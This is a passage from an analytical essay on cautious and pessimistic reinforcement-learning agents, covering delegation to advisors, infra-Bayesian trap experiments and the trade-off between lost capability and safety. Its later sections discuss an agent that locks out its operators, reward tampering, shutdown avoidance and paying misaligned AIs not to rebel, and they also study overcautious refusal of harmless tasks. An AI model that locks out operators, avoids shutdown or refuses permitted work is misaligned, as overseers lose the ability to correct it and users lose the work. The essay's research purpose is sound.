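A requirement below 0.5 gives the agent more freedom. If it must average at least 0.4 a day over its whole life, it could work for the first 80% of its life and then press, averaging 0.4 in the bad world and 0.6 in the good one. This plan is as robust as never pressing, since both meet the requirement whatever *p* is. Mogensen and Thorstad note that an agent can use other criteria to choose among equally robust options. If this agent chooses by expected value and its estimate of *p* is above 0.5, it will prefer pressing late to never pressing.

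The requirement then lets the agent gamble with the difference between what it can guarantee and what it needs. This removes some residual pessimism, but only to the extent that the designer is willing to accept the risk. A designer who can't accept ruin even at the end of the agent's life has to set a requirement that rules out pressing altogether.

Robust satisficing therefore mostly moves residual pessimism from the agent's beliefs into its requirement. This can be an improvement, because people often know what outcome they need but have no basis for choosing the width of a credal set. But a requirement expresses what someone wants, so evidence about the world will not correct one that is too low or too high.

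## Asking for help as a way around traps

The decision rules discussed so far only affect what the agent does without new information about the button. But an agent that can't safely test an action may be able to learn about it from someone who already knows. Most people who avoid death cap mushrooms, for example, have never eaten one and avoid them because somebody told them to.

Researchers have proved several theorems about agents that can let a helper make a decision in their place. The theorems differ mainly in how good the helper must be and how much the agent must know beforehand.

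### An advisor who never falls into traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers an agent that either acts or delegates to an advisor in each round. The advisor picks from the same actions as the agent, which sees the advisor's choice and the resulting state. The agent knows from the start what every state is worth. It starts with a uniform prior over *N* hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves.

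The advisor must be "sane" under each hypothesis. A sane advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward still achievable in the long run. In every state, it also has a probability of more than *ε* of taking an action that is optimal for a very patient agent. With *ε* = 0.01, the advisor can choose suboptimal actions nearly 99% of the time, as long as they do no lasting damage. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the idea made the much stronger assumption that the optimal action was the advisor's most likely choice.

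The agent divides its life into intervals and proceeds as follows.

1. At the start of an interval, it picks a hypothesis by posterior sampling and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on its list. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates.
3. After each round, it updates its probabilities on everything it saw, including the advisor's choice.
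4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold *η*.

The agent can take an action it hasn't seen the advisor take, as long as it is fairly confident that the advisor could take that action in the same state. Kosoy explains this in a correction printed in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*.

Suppose the advisor knows which world the button is in. In world B, the advisor never presses it. In world G, the advisor presses it on 10% of the days when it is in charge and goes to work on the others, which does no lasting harm because it can still press later. The agent starts at even odds. When the agent samples world G, the best action is to press, but the advisor would never press in world B, so the agent delegates. If the advisor presses, the world is G and every later day is worth 1. If the advisor goes to work, the odds of G fall by a tenth. With *η*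 = 0.01, the agent discards G after 44 delegated days without a press and works from then on. In world G, the chance that the advisor lets 44 such days pass is just under 1%. Like the lamp in the discussion of traps, the advisor gives the agent evidence about which world it is in, so the agent never has to risk pressing the button while it is in doubt.

Without the threshold, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion could keep the agent delegating. With it, the agent may discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most *η* × (*N* − 1).

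The number of delegations stays small because the agent can't learn forever. Each delegation is expected to yield at least a certain amount of information, roughly *η* × *ε*, and the agent's initial uncertainty is only ln *N*. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most about

ln *N* / (*η* × *ε*)

leaving out constants. With ten hypotheses, *η* = 0.001 and *ε* = 0.1, this is about 23,000, which is a lot for a surgeon's assistant but not for software that makes millions of decisions.

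If the designer adjusts the threshold and the intervals to the discount factor, the bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of 1 − *γ*. A life ten thousand times longer cuts the bound by a factor of ten and requires about ten times as many delegations. Regret is measured against the optimal policy, so the agent can do far better than its advisor. It can do this in a single life without resets, in worlds that contain traps.

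A human advisor won't always be sane. If an advisor plays Russian roulette once and survives, an agent that treats everything the advisor might do as safe could have them play every day. In 2021 Kosoy proposed a "Hippocratic principle" for such cases, under which an AI shouldn't make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than leaving the user alone. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes a scheme in which the user regularly estimates the chances of success and failure over the coming hours and months. The AI randomly samples, say, five courses of action from its model of what the user would do in the next hour, and picks the one it expects to leave the user most optimistic. If the user alone runs a 1% risk of disaster in that hour, the AI runs at most a 5% risk, because at least one of the five samples would have to be disastrous. The AI takes over only when the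 expected benefit outweighs the extra risk. The scheme still requires the user to judge their own risk correctly.

### A pessimist with a mentor

The agent that Cohen and Hutter designed, which plans against the worst case on its list of probable world-models, relies on its mentor to try anything new. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the reward *X* that this mentor would earn in this world. Let *Y* be the highest worst-case value that the agent can achieve by itself, and *Z* a random number between 0 and 2. The agent defers to the mentor if

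*X* > *Y* + *Z*

or if *Y* is 0, meaning that it can guarantee itself nothing. If the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent's worst case is 0.4, the agent defers with a probability of 25%. If the mentor would earn only 0.5, the probability is 5%.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least that of the mentor's. If the mentor's policy stayed better by some fixed amount, the agent would keep deferring with at least some fixed probability, often for many steps in a row, and would keep collecting data on what happens under the mentor's policy. With enough data, all the models on its list would come to predict those results accurately, so the worst-case value of imitating the mentor would be close to its true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, it would then choose one at least about as good as the mentor's. Once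 the agent's worst-case value has caught up, *X* rarely exceeds *Y* by enough for the agent to defer, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, worth 1, and tails, worth 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

This guarantee compares the agent with what the mentor could earn from the agent's present position, so an agent already in a trap could still satisfy it. A second theorem covers actions that might lead into a trap. For every event in a broad class that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to define the event or be able to recognize it, but the agent's class of models must include one that can detect it within the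 available time and memory.

The proof uses a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of twin to trap AIXI in a dogma. Here too, no evidence from before the event can reduce the twin's probability relative to that of the true world. If *β* is high enough, the twin will probably stay on the agent's list. Causing the event is then worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent does something else or defers.

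The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − *β*) / (the prior weight of the twin)

If the twin has a weight of one in a million, a 95% pessimistic agent (*β* = 0.95) gets a bound of 50,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% requires *β* = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor makes every decision. This could raise the weight of the true model, and the twin's weight would rise with it.

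The theorem, which Cohen and Hutter sum up as "pessimists respect precedent", applies to good events too. At such a high *β*, the agent would leave both a first successful cure and a first explosion to the mentor, because both are unprecedented.

Both theorems assume realizability for the world and the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter argue that this assumption hardly matters if the class of worlds is as large as AIXI's, but they have no practical algorithm for a class that large. The performance results also hold only in the limit, so they don't establish how long the agent will need its mentor.

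### How often an agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has no beliefs about the world. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks what a mentor would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent never observes this chance. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances in all rounds. A low average risk isn't enough, because small risks add up over many rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore want the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

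They also assume what they call local generalization, which means that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. Let *s* and *s*′ be two situations, described by lists of numbers. If the agent is in *s* and does what the mentor would do in *s*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

*L* × (the distance between *s* and *s*′)

where *L* is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same treatment. If *L* is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the second like the first adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

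Still, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. To see why, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and knowing which one doesn't help with the other sections. A wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and most dangerous in the middle. With *L* = 1, a wrong action adds an average risk of one in 40,000.

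An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns about at most a tenth of the sections. It can only guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds only a tiny risk of catastrophe, but together they leave the agent about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding it. The agent can't learn from its mistakes because it never observes the risks it has taken.

The example works because the mentor's policy has no overall pattern. The agent can succeed if the policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn in an ordinary prediction problem. For instance, if the mentor follows one of eight known rules, a learner that sees the right answer after every guess can make at most three mistakes by following the majority of the rules that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules.

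### Three steps to a guarantee

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that seek reward in a world with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. The agent starts with no knowledge of this world and learns only from the mentor's answers. The proof turns an ordinary learner into a safe one in three steps, called reductions. Suppose there are 100 million rounds, two actions, eight possible rules for the mentor and *L* = 1, and each state is described by a single number between 0 and 1.

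The first reduction limits how often the learner asks for help. The learner asks for the right answer in a random 1% of rounds, rather than seeing it in every round, and ignores the other rounds. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most a hundred times larger, or 300 instead of 3.

The second limits the harm from each mistake. When the learner proposes an action, the agent looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked and the mentor took that same action. If the distance is more than 0.0001, the agent asks and does as the mentor does. Otherwise it follows the proposal. By local generalization, each mistake then adds at most 0.0001 to the total risk, so 300 mistakes add at most 0.03. These extra questions are also limited in number, because each one makes nearby states familiar. Covering the whole range takes on the order of 10,000 of them, compared with the million random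 ones.

The third reduction extends the result from safety to reward without changing the algorithm. The agent may lose reward by ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached, or by acting worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches. The bound from the second step applies to any quantity that satisfies local generalization. Here the next-state probabilities must satisfy it too, so the bound also limits how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret over *T* rounds is at most *T* + 1 times that bound, which here comes to about 0.03 per round. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's comparison, this one starts the agent and the mentor from the same state, so an agent that gets trapped in a bad state while its mentor reaches a good one has failed.

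A smaller distance limit makes mistakes cheaper but requires more questions. If *n* numbers describe each state, Plaut and colleagues balance the two so that regret and questions both grow roughly as

*T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)

This growth is always slower than *T*, so average regret and the share of rounds with questions both go to zero. With *n* = 1 the exponent is 3/4, and reducing both to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. With *n* = 10 it takes about 10²² times as many. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that growth for large *n* is "only barely" slower than *T*, and suggest that starting from existing data could help a great deal.

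They also acknowledge that the agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognizing when a situation is unfamiliar. That is a major unsolved problem in machine learning. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but if the danger jumps just above 3 mm, its measure of distance must already treat the two spots on the X-ray as very different.

### What a helper can't know

Asking a helper who knows more than the agent can remove pessimism that the agent's own experience never would. This works for one-shot choices, since a traveller who asks a local where to eat does as well as the local on the first night. The agent can benefit from help right away, though it needs many rounds to stop depending on it. Asking can also inform the agent about consequences it never observes. The cleaning robot could learn which solvent to avoid from a building manager who hears the neighbour's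 complaints.

If the advisor can't tell world G from world B either, it must press the button with the same probability in both. If that probability is above zero, the advisor isn't safe in world B, and if it is zero, the advisor never takes the optimal action in world G. Such an advisor can't be sane in both worlds, so Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply. The theorem guarantees optimal performance only because it assumes an advisor whose behaviour already reveals which actions are traps.

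The other guarantees still hold, but they are weaker because regret is now measured against the mentor's performance. If the mentor goes to work every day for fear of the button, an agent that does the same has no regret, even in world G. An agent also has no regret if it follows a mentor who presses the button on a hunch in world B. Any remaining pessimism or recklessness comes from the mentor, and the agent's experience can't correct it.

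A mentor can steer the agent away from a danger without understanding it. Cohen and Hutter note that people who had to veto harmful plans might not recognize one, though we might still trust them never to stumble on such a complicated plan themselves. This helps against strange plans, but not when the mentor faces the same decision as the agent, such as whether to switch on the unprecedented machine from the discussion of one-shot choices. For effects on the distant future, there is nobody to ask. Plaut and colleagues (2024) say it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. This is sensible where abstaining is safe, but it leaves the agent as cautious as before.

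### Laws about the helper

Nobody seems to have combined any of these results with infra-Bayesian laws, although Kosoy thought it might be possible for Cohen and Hutter's agent. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* presents delegation and infra-Bayesianism as separate parts of Kosoy's programme. Combining them would require dropping the assumption of realizability, which all three approaches need in some form. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of complete hypotheses, one of which is true. Plaut and colleagues' approach needs no model of the world, but it requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class, and a human mentor may be as hard to describe as the rest of the world.

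The button problem gives some idea of what a merger could achieve. As before, let the law "G" have weight *w* and the vague law "G or B" have the rest. Suppose both laws also guarantee that the advisor never presses in world B and presses on at least 10% of delegated days in world G. Delegating until the advisor presses is then worth nearly 1 a day under "G" over a long life. Under "G or B" it is worth 0.5, because Murphy chooses B and the advisor keeps going to work. The score is about

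*w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5*w*

which beats the 0.5 from always working for any *w* above zero. Without an advisor, *w* had to exceed 0.5 before the agent would press.

But if the vague law doesn't constrain the advisor, Murphy can choose world B and have the advisor press the button on the first delegated day. Delegating then scores about *w*, the same as when the agent presses the button itself, and the threshold returns to 0.5. Watching the advisor go to work doesn't help, because the vague law allows that too. The agent could learn to trust the advisor from how it handles other dangers, but it would still have to assume that the advisor knows about this one.

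## Is the remaining caution a cost in capability or a gain in safety?

Some of the agent's caution is permanent when nobody can tell it what it needs to know. Whether that is a fault depends on what the caution prevents. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy described safe exploration as avoiding both "Bayesian paranoia" and traps. One experiment has measured the losses from too much caution and from too little.

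### The trap bandit

The experiment is in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, as is the earlier bandit with ranges of probabilities. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each run takes place in either a safe or a risky world. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported results imply that each run has 100 pulls and that this chance is 1%.

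In a risky world, the trap arm therefore averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull. The other arm yields 0.3, so each pull of the trap arm adds 9.6 to the agent's regret. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4.

All the agents start with even odds on which arm pays more. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. Some are "greedy", always taking the action with the highest expected reward, and others use Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such prior on risk and takes the worst case over the two kinds of world. As a result, it looks for the arm that pays less and stays with it.

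| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
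| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with the wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. The wrong prior was also extreme, since it put the chance of a risky world at 1% when the truth was 99%. If *r* is the probability of a risky world, a greedy Bayesian that has identified the better-paying arm pulls it only if

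0.7 − 10*r* > 0.3

that is, if *r* is below 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 5% would therefore have avoided the trap arm too.

When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent loses nearly all of the 40 points it could lose. In a risky world, an agent that pulls the higher-reward arm until the first catastrophe loses about 609 points on average over 100 pulls. Caution therefore improves the average score if more than about 6% of worlds are risky, ignoring the few pulls needed to tell the arms apart.

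The "trap" in this experiment is also milder than the traps discussed earlier, because the agent can recover from it. A Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls the trap arm 100 times on average before the first catastrophe. That loss proves the world is risky, so the agent switches to the other arm for good. Its total regret averages about 960, however long it lives. An infra-Bayesian agent in a safe world would lose 0.4 on almost every pull, or about 400,000 over a million pulls, because it avoids the arm it would have to test.

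A long-lived agent would need to give only a little weight to the possibility that the world is safe before testing the arm became worthwhile. If the agent has a second law under which the world is safe, with weight *w*, and plans ahead instead of choosing greedily, it should test the better-paying arm until the first catastrophe when *w* is above about 94% for 100 pulls, but only about 0.25% for a million pulls. If the catastrophe instead reduced every later reward to 0, the threshold would level off at about 43%, however long the agent lived. The experiment is therefore evidence about large losses over a short horizon and doesn't test what an agent should do about permanent losses.

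### The case for safety

The remaining caution makes people safer only if catastrophes outweigh the gains the agent gives up, novelty is a sign of danger, and holding back is safe.

By design, one catastrophe in the trap bandit cancels the advantage of 2,500 pulls of the better arm in a safe world. But maximin doesn't take this imbalance into account. If a catastrophe reduced the reward by only 50, the trap arm would yield an average of 0.2 per pull in a risky world, just 0.1 less than the other arm, and would still yield 0.4 more in a safe world. The infra-Bayesian agent would still refuse it, whereas a greedy Bayesian would refuse it only if the chance of a risky world were above 80%.

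Caution sometimes reduces expected return very little. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 but could bring as little as 44, while another is certain to bring 310. (Both also get the same small amount later.) Few people would object to an agent that gave up one point on average to avoid the possible 44.

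Cohen and Hutter designed their agent around the link between novelty and danger. They want an advanced agent to try a new sequence of actions only when it is quite sure that its model of the world extends to that sequence. A weak agent in a simple world could repeat what it has seen its mentor do in the same state, but an agent in a complex world rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it needs a more general form of caution.

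In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) want the agent to learn for itself when to be cautious and what caution requires, because designers can't foresee every situation and make mistakes when they build in safety rules for particular tasks. The agent uses an early version of the method that Mohammedalamen and Bowling later applied to unobserved rewards, and measures its uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. In a series of tasks where the cautious action became less and less obvious, the agent learned caution without task-specific safety information.

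One reason to be wary of novelty is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an unplanned change is more likely to make things worse than better. Another is that an agent choosing the best-looking plan tends to choose one it has overestimated. This matters especially when the agent must learn from a fixed set of records and can't test its conclusions. For that situation, *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) recommends acting as if the world were "plausibly worse than you observed it to be". The agent then overestimates fewer plans but underestimates more. A single parameter sets the amount of pessimism, from none to the maximum.

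These are reasons to expect somewhat worse results from novelty, but an agent that plans for Murphy expects much worse. One commenter who was learning about infra-Bayesianism gave the example of a quiz with five options per question. Someone who guesses every answer will get about 20% right, but if Murphy chose the guesses, they would all be wrong. The commenter said that ordinary ignorance brings some good luck along with the bad.

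The trap bandit also has a safe fallback, because the worse arm yields 0.3 in every world. Many real decisions, including those about climate policy, have no such fallback. For example, an agent that controls a patient's ventilator could harm the patient by doing nothing.

### The case from lost capability

The most direct objection is that people lose the benefits of whatever the agent refuses to do. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent earned less than half of what it could have. If the better arm were a new medicine, patients would miss out on that benefit, although nothing in the agent's record would look like a failure.

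Extreme pessimism can also stop an agent from doing its job at all. García and Fernández report a result by Chris Gaskett from 2003, which concerns an algorithm of Heger's called Q̂-learning. For each action in each state, the algorithm keeps an estimate of the worst possible return, and updates it by the rule

new estimate = the smaller of (old estimate) and (reward + *γ* × the best estimate in the next state)

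Under this rule, an estimate can fall but never rise, so no number of good results can undo a bad one, however unlikely the bad one was. Gaskett tested the algorithm in a simulated world with a cliff, where actions had partly random effects. In García and Fernández's summary, the algorithm's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

Gaskett also tried a compromise in which the agent assumes that, at each later step, it will take its worst action with probability *β* and its best action otherwise. With *β* = 0.5, this agent was about as pessimistic as the original agent, but it reached the goal in some cases, which the original did not.

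An infra-Bayesian agent avoids part of this problem because it goes by the worst expected value instead of the worst outcome. But if its law doesn't limit the risk of a slip, it may be just as unable to move.

People may also replace a cautious agent with a bolder one. In a safe world, the bold agent earns about 70 points in 100 pulls and the cautious one about 30. Even in a risky world, an agent that always pulls the trap arm has a 37% chance of getting through 100 pulls without a catastrophe, and its record then looks the same as it would in a safe world. An operator who compares the two agents' records may therefore choose the bold one in a world where caution is needed.

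The cautious agent may still be right about the danger, but its caution protects people only while they keep using the agent, or while some rule keeps them from using the alternative. A designer who wants the caution to last therefore has a reason to reduce how much capability it sacrifices, for example by giving the agent a mentor instead of letting it refuse everything it can't test.

### Whose worst case counts

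Both cases assume that the agent's rewards measure what people care about. Maximin protects the agent's own objective, and an agent can work hard to protect an objective that its designers got wrong.

An agent that manages a reservoir might have to decide whether to let its operators change its instructions. It believes its chance of achieving its present objective is between 0.2 and 0.95 if it allows changes, and between 0.5 and 0.6 if it locks the operators out. A Bayesian agent that used the middle of each range would compare 0.575 with 0.55 and allow changes. The maximin agent compares the lower ends, 0.2 and 0.5, and locks the operators out.

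If the agent were less sure that a lockout would work, and put the probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, maximin would favour letting the operators in. Pessimism therefore makes an agent easier to correct only if the agent is more uncertain about the results of resisting people than about what they will do. If it understands locks better than it understands people, pessimism could instead make it resist correction.

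One possible remedy is value learning, in which the agent's objective depends on what people want and the agent has to learn what that is. In an online discussion, the commenter with the quiz example asked whether infra-Bayesianism could work this way, with human values as an unknown part of the environment. Murphy would then choose the least favourable values that the evidence still allowed. The commenter wondered whether such an agent would study human values to limit Murphy's choices, or would see no point in it because Murphy would pick the worst case anyway.

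Whether the remaining caution reduces capability or improves safety depends on which environments the agent considers possible. Suppose people want either A or B, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what they want and 0 for doing the other. Asking them first reduces the reward by 0.1. Without asking, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of only 0.5, by tossing a coin. If it asks and follows the answer, it gets 0.9 either way. Murphy can choose what people want but can't stop the agent from responding to the answer, so asking raises the worst-case reward.

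A third possibility is that people want nothing changed, in which case A and B are both worth 0. Leaving things alone is worth 0.6 whatever people want. If the agent asks, its worst case is hearing that people want nothing changed, which leaves it with 0.5. So it leaves things alone without asking, and even if people want A, it never finds out. A Bayesian who considered the three possibilities equally likely would value asking at about 0.77 and would ask. The maximin agent's behaviour is safe in an obvious sense, but the agent no longer tries to learn what people want.

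Another commenter in that discussion pointed out that worst-case reasoning also complicates value learning, because the utility function that leads to good behaviour depends on how the agent makes decisions. In the example, a designer could get the agent to ask at least sometimes by rating inaction at 0.4 whenever people want A or B, although people would rate it at 0.6. Such numbers might work well in a maximin agent, but they would make little sense to the people who had to check them.

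### Ignorance or intent

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether traps deserve so much attention. Shah thought it extremely unlikely that an AI system would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about a system that works against people and causes one on purpose. If Shah is right, much of the safety case for caution fails, because caution about unknown effects wouldn't stop an agent that knows the effects and wants them.

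Kosoy replied that most catastrophes that look intentional can also be described as the result of ignorance. For example, an agent that tampers with the channel delivering its reward looks like it is deliberately acting against its designers. But one can also say that the agent doesn't know which states are "corrupt", meaning that the reward signal there no longer matches what the designers intended. Kosoy similarly treats attacks on the user, corruption of the agent's inputs and harmful changes to its own program as traps.

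Kosoy's other example was a hypothesis that is like a hostile agent. It predicts everything correctly until a false prediction could lead the agent into disaster. The agent relying on it is merely ignorant, even though the hypothesis has an intention. A delegating agent would then notice that its hypotheses disagree about something important and would let its advisor decide. The advisor's choice would be evidence against the hostile hypothesis.

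Shah objected that an agent with a fixed reward function has no reason to consider some of its rewards false. Kosoy answered that the designer need only take every hypothesis that includes corrupt states and replace those states with one that the agent can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0.

Kosoy's change has a large effect on a pessimistic agent. Suppose honest work is worth 0.5 a day and tampering would make the reward signal show 1 forever. If the signal counts as the true reward under every law in the agent's class, tampering is worth 1 even in the worst case, and the maximin agent tampers. Now suppose one law, with weight *w*, guarantees that the signal remains valid after tampering, and another does not guarantee this. With Kosoy's change, Murphy makes tampering worth 0 under the second law. The agent then faces the button problem again and tampers only if *w* is above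 one half.

In this example, pessimism protects people only after a designer has included the possibility of corruption and given it a low value. Shah made a similar point in reply, saying that the main difficulty seemed to be getting the right set of hypotheses. Shah also expected many more hypotheses to describe capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy didn't think safety needed a special prior, because any system powerful enough to threaten humanity must already have detailed models of people, and modelling an advisor as well shouldn't be much harder.

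Shah then described an AI that wants paperclips and builds a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realize that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy answered that the advisor wouldn't build something they didn't understand, so the agent couldn't either. To make this less restrictive, the advisor would explain complicated plans in a kind of diary, and the agent would have to write an explanation that the advisor could have written. Kosoy admitted that this isn't enough by itself, because the agent could list every argument for a plan and none against it.

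The formal version depends on similar assumptions. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the advisor may become unreliable in a corrupt state but never leads the agent into one from an uncorrupted state. Kosoy calls this assumption unrealistic for humans. The model is also unsuitable for studying how AI could help prevent catastrophes, because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid them all.

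Kosoy is right that one can often describe a hostile act as a mistake about which states are bad. But the agent's caution won't correct such a mistake unless the agent's hypotheses already allow for it. Kosoy also says that the agent's destruction is a trap from the agent's point of view, since it can't be undone. If an agent also treats being switched off as a trap, its caution gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

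### Caution in an agent with the wrong goal

Caution might still restrain an agent with the wrong goal if the agent has something to lose. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue this in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AIs so that each additional dollar, or unit of computing power, matters less to them than the one before. Companies could then pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. This is ordinary risk aversion, which applies even when the AI knows all the probabilities, whereas maximin is a response to not knowing them.

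Their main example is an AI whose utility from wealth of *x* dollars is

1 − e^(−0.01*x*)

The AI's utility from *x* dollars, 1 − e^(−0.01*x*), can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. Suppose the AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of making it immensely rich, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Rebelling is worth at most 0.5. A promised payment of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)), which exceeds 0.5 once *x* reaches about 394. An AI that valued all dollars equally would want more than half the universe's resources in exchange for not rebelling, even if it fully trusted the promise.

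No payment can deter a rebellion if the AI thinks the rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Forethought therefore recommends the method for AIs that are not yet confident of winning. These AIs could help to align the more powerful ones that follow. Too much risk aversion is also harmful. An AI with a 99% chance of stealing $10 should prefer the 51% chance of $394, but it would steal the $10 if the 0.01 in its utility function were above about 0.07.

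Knightian uncertainty could undermine such a deal. If the AI knew only that the chance of payment was between 0.3 and 0.9, a maximin agent would value any promise at no more than 0.3 and would prefer the rebellion at 0.5. Some readers of the proposal worried that a risk-averse AI would see people as an unpredictable threat and take over to remove that threat. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this counts in favour of rebelling, but they calculate that a slightly larger payment would outweigh it. Their calculation relies on the AI having probabilities for what people will do, so a larger payment may not help if the agent assumes the worst about people.

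A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a different objection, that cautious AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would lose the warning that earlier, failed rebellions might have given. The reply was that an AI that revealed its misalignment in return for payment would give a similar warning without the damage. The LessWrong discussion *risk averse ais* includes the counterargument that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from a deal. It also includes the worry that trained caution would spread to everything the AI does, including making deals.

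Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested how well such training carries over to new situations. They wrote descriptions of a character that is "risk-averse, not timid" and has the utility function above, then trained four language models to behave as if they always had the description in front of them. Some tests used unfamiliar formats, such as choices the model had to make through a software tool. On these, the best versions of two Qwen models picked the right option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the standard questions.

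The results for two Gemma models were less encouraging. Direct training worked at least as well for them on the unfamiliar formats. The larger one also answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to saving lives. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. These were stated choices in invented situations, so they don't establish how a misaligned AI would respond to a real chance to rebel. But they suggest that developers can train caution into a model more easily than they can control how cautious it becomes or where it applies that caution.

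### When each verdict holds

For an agent that has the right objective, the trade comes down to a comparison of two losses. Let *L* be what caution saves in a dangerous world, *G* what it gives up in a safe one, and *r* the probability that the world is dangerous. Caution is worthwhile on average if *r* is greater than

*G* / (*G* + *L*)

In the trap bandit the threshold was about 6%. If *L* is a million times as large as *G*, it is about one in a million. An infra-Bayesian agent that holds a single vague law in effect assumes *r* is above the threshold, whatever its value. This assumption is reasonable when *L* is enormous and nobody can rule out the danger, but it is hard to defend when *L* and *G* are similar in size.

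When an agent that runs a chemical plant refuses an untested procedure, its remaining caution is a gain in safety if an accident could kill thousands of people and the staff can keep the plant running in the usual way. The agent's laws must also count those deaths as a loss, and the owners must accept a lower output than they could expect from a bolder system.

The remaining caution is mainly a loss of capability when a laboratory agent refuses to mix two unfamiliar chemicals in a sealed chamber. The worst result is a ruined sample, and a single trial would show what the mixture does. If the agent has a long life ahead and still refuses, its designers have probably put too much into one vague law. Caution is also a loss when refusing does as much harm as the act the agent fears, as it could with the ventilator.

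When the reservoir agent locks out its operators, its caution makes people less safe. Its objective is wrong or leaves out something important, and it is less sure of what people will do than of its own ability to stop them. More pessimism about people would only give it a stronger reason to keep them out. Its designers would have to change what it counts as a loss, so that a reservoir nobody can correct is among the worst cases it tries to avoid.
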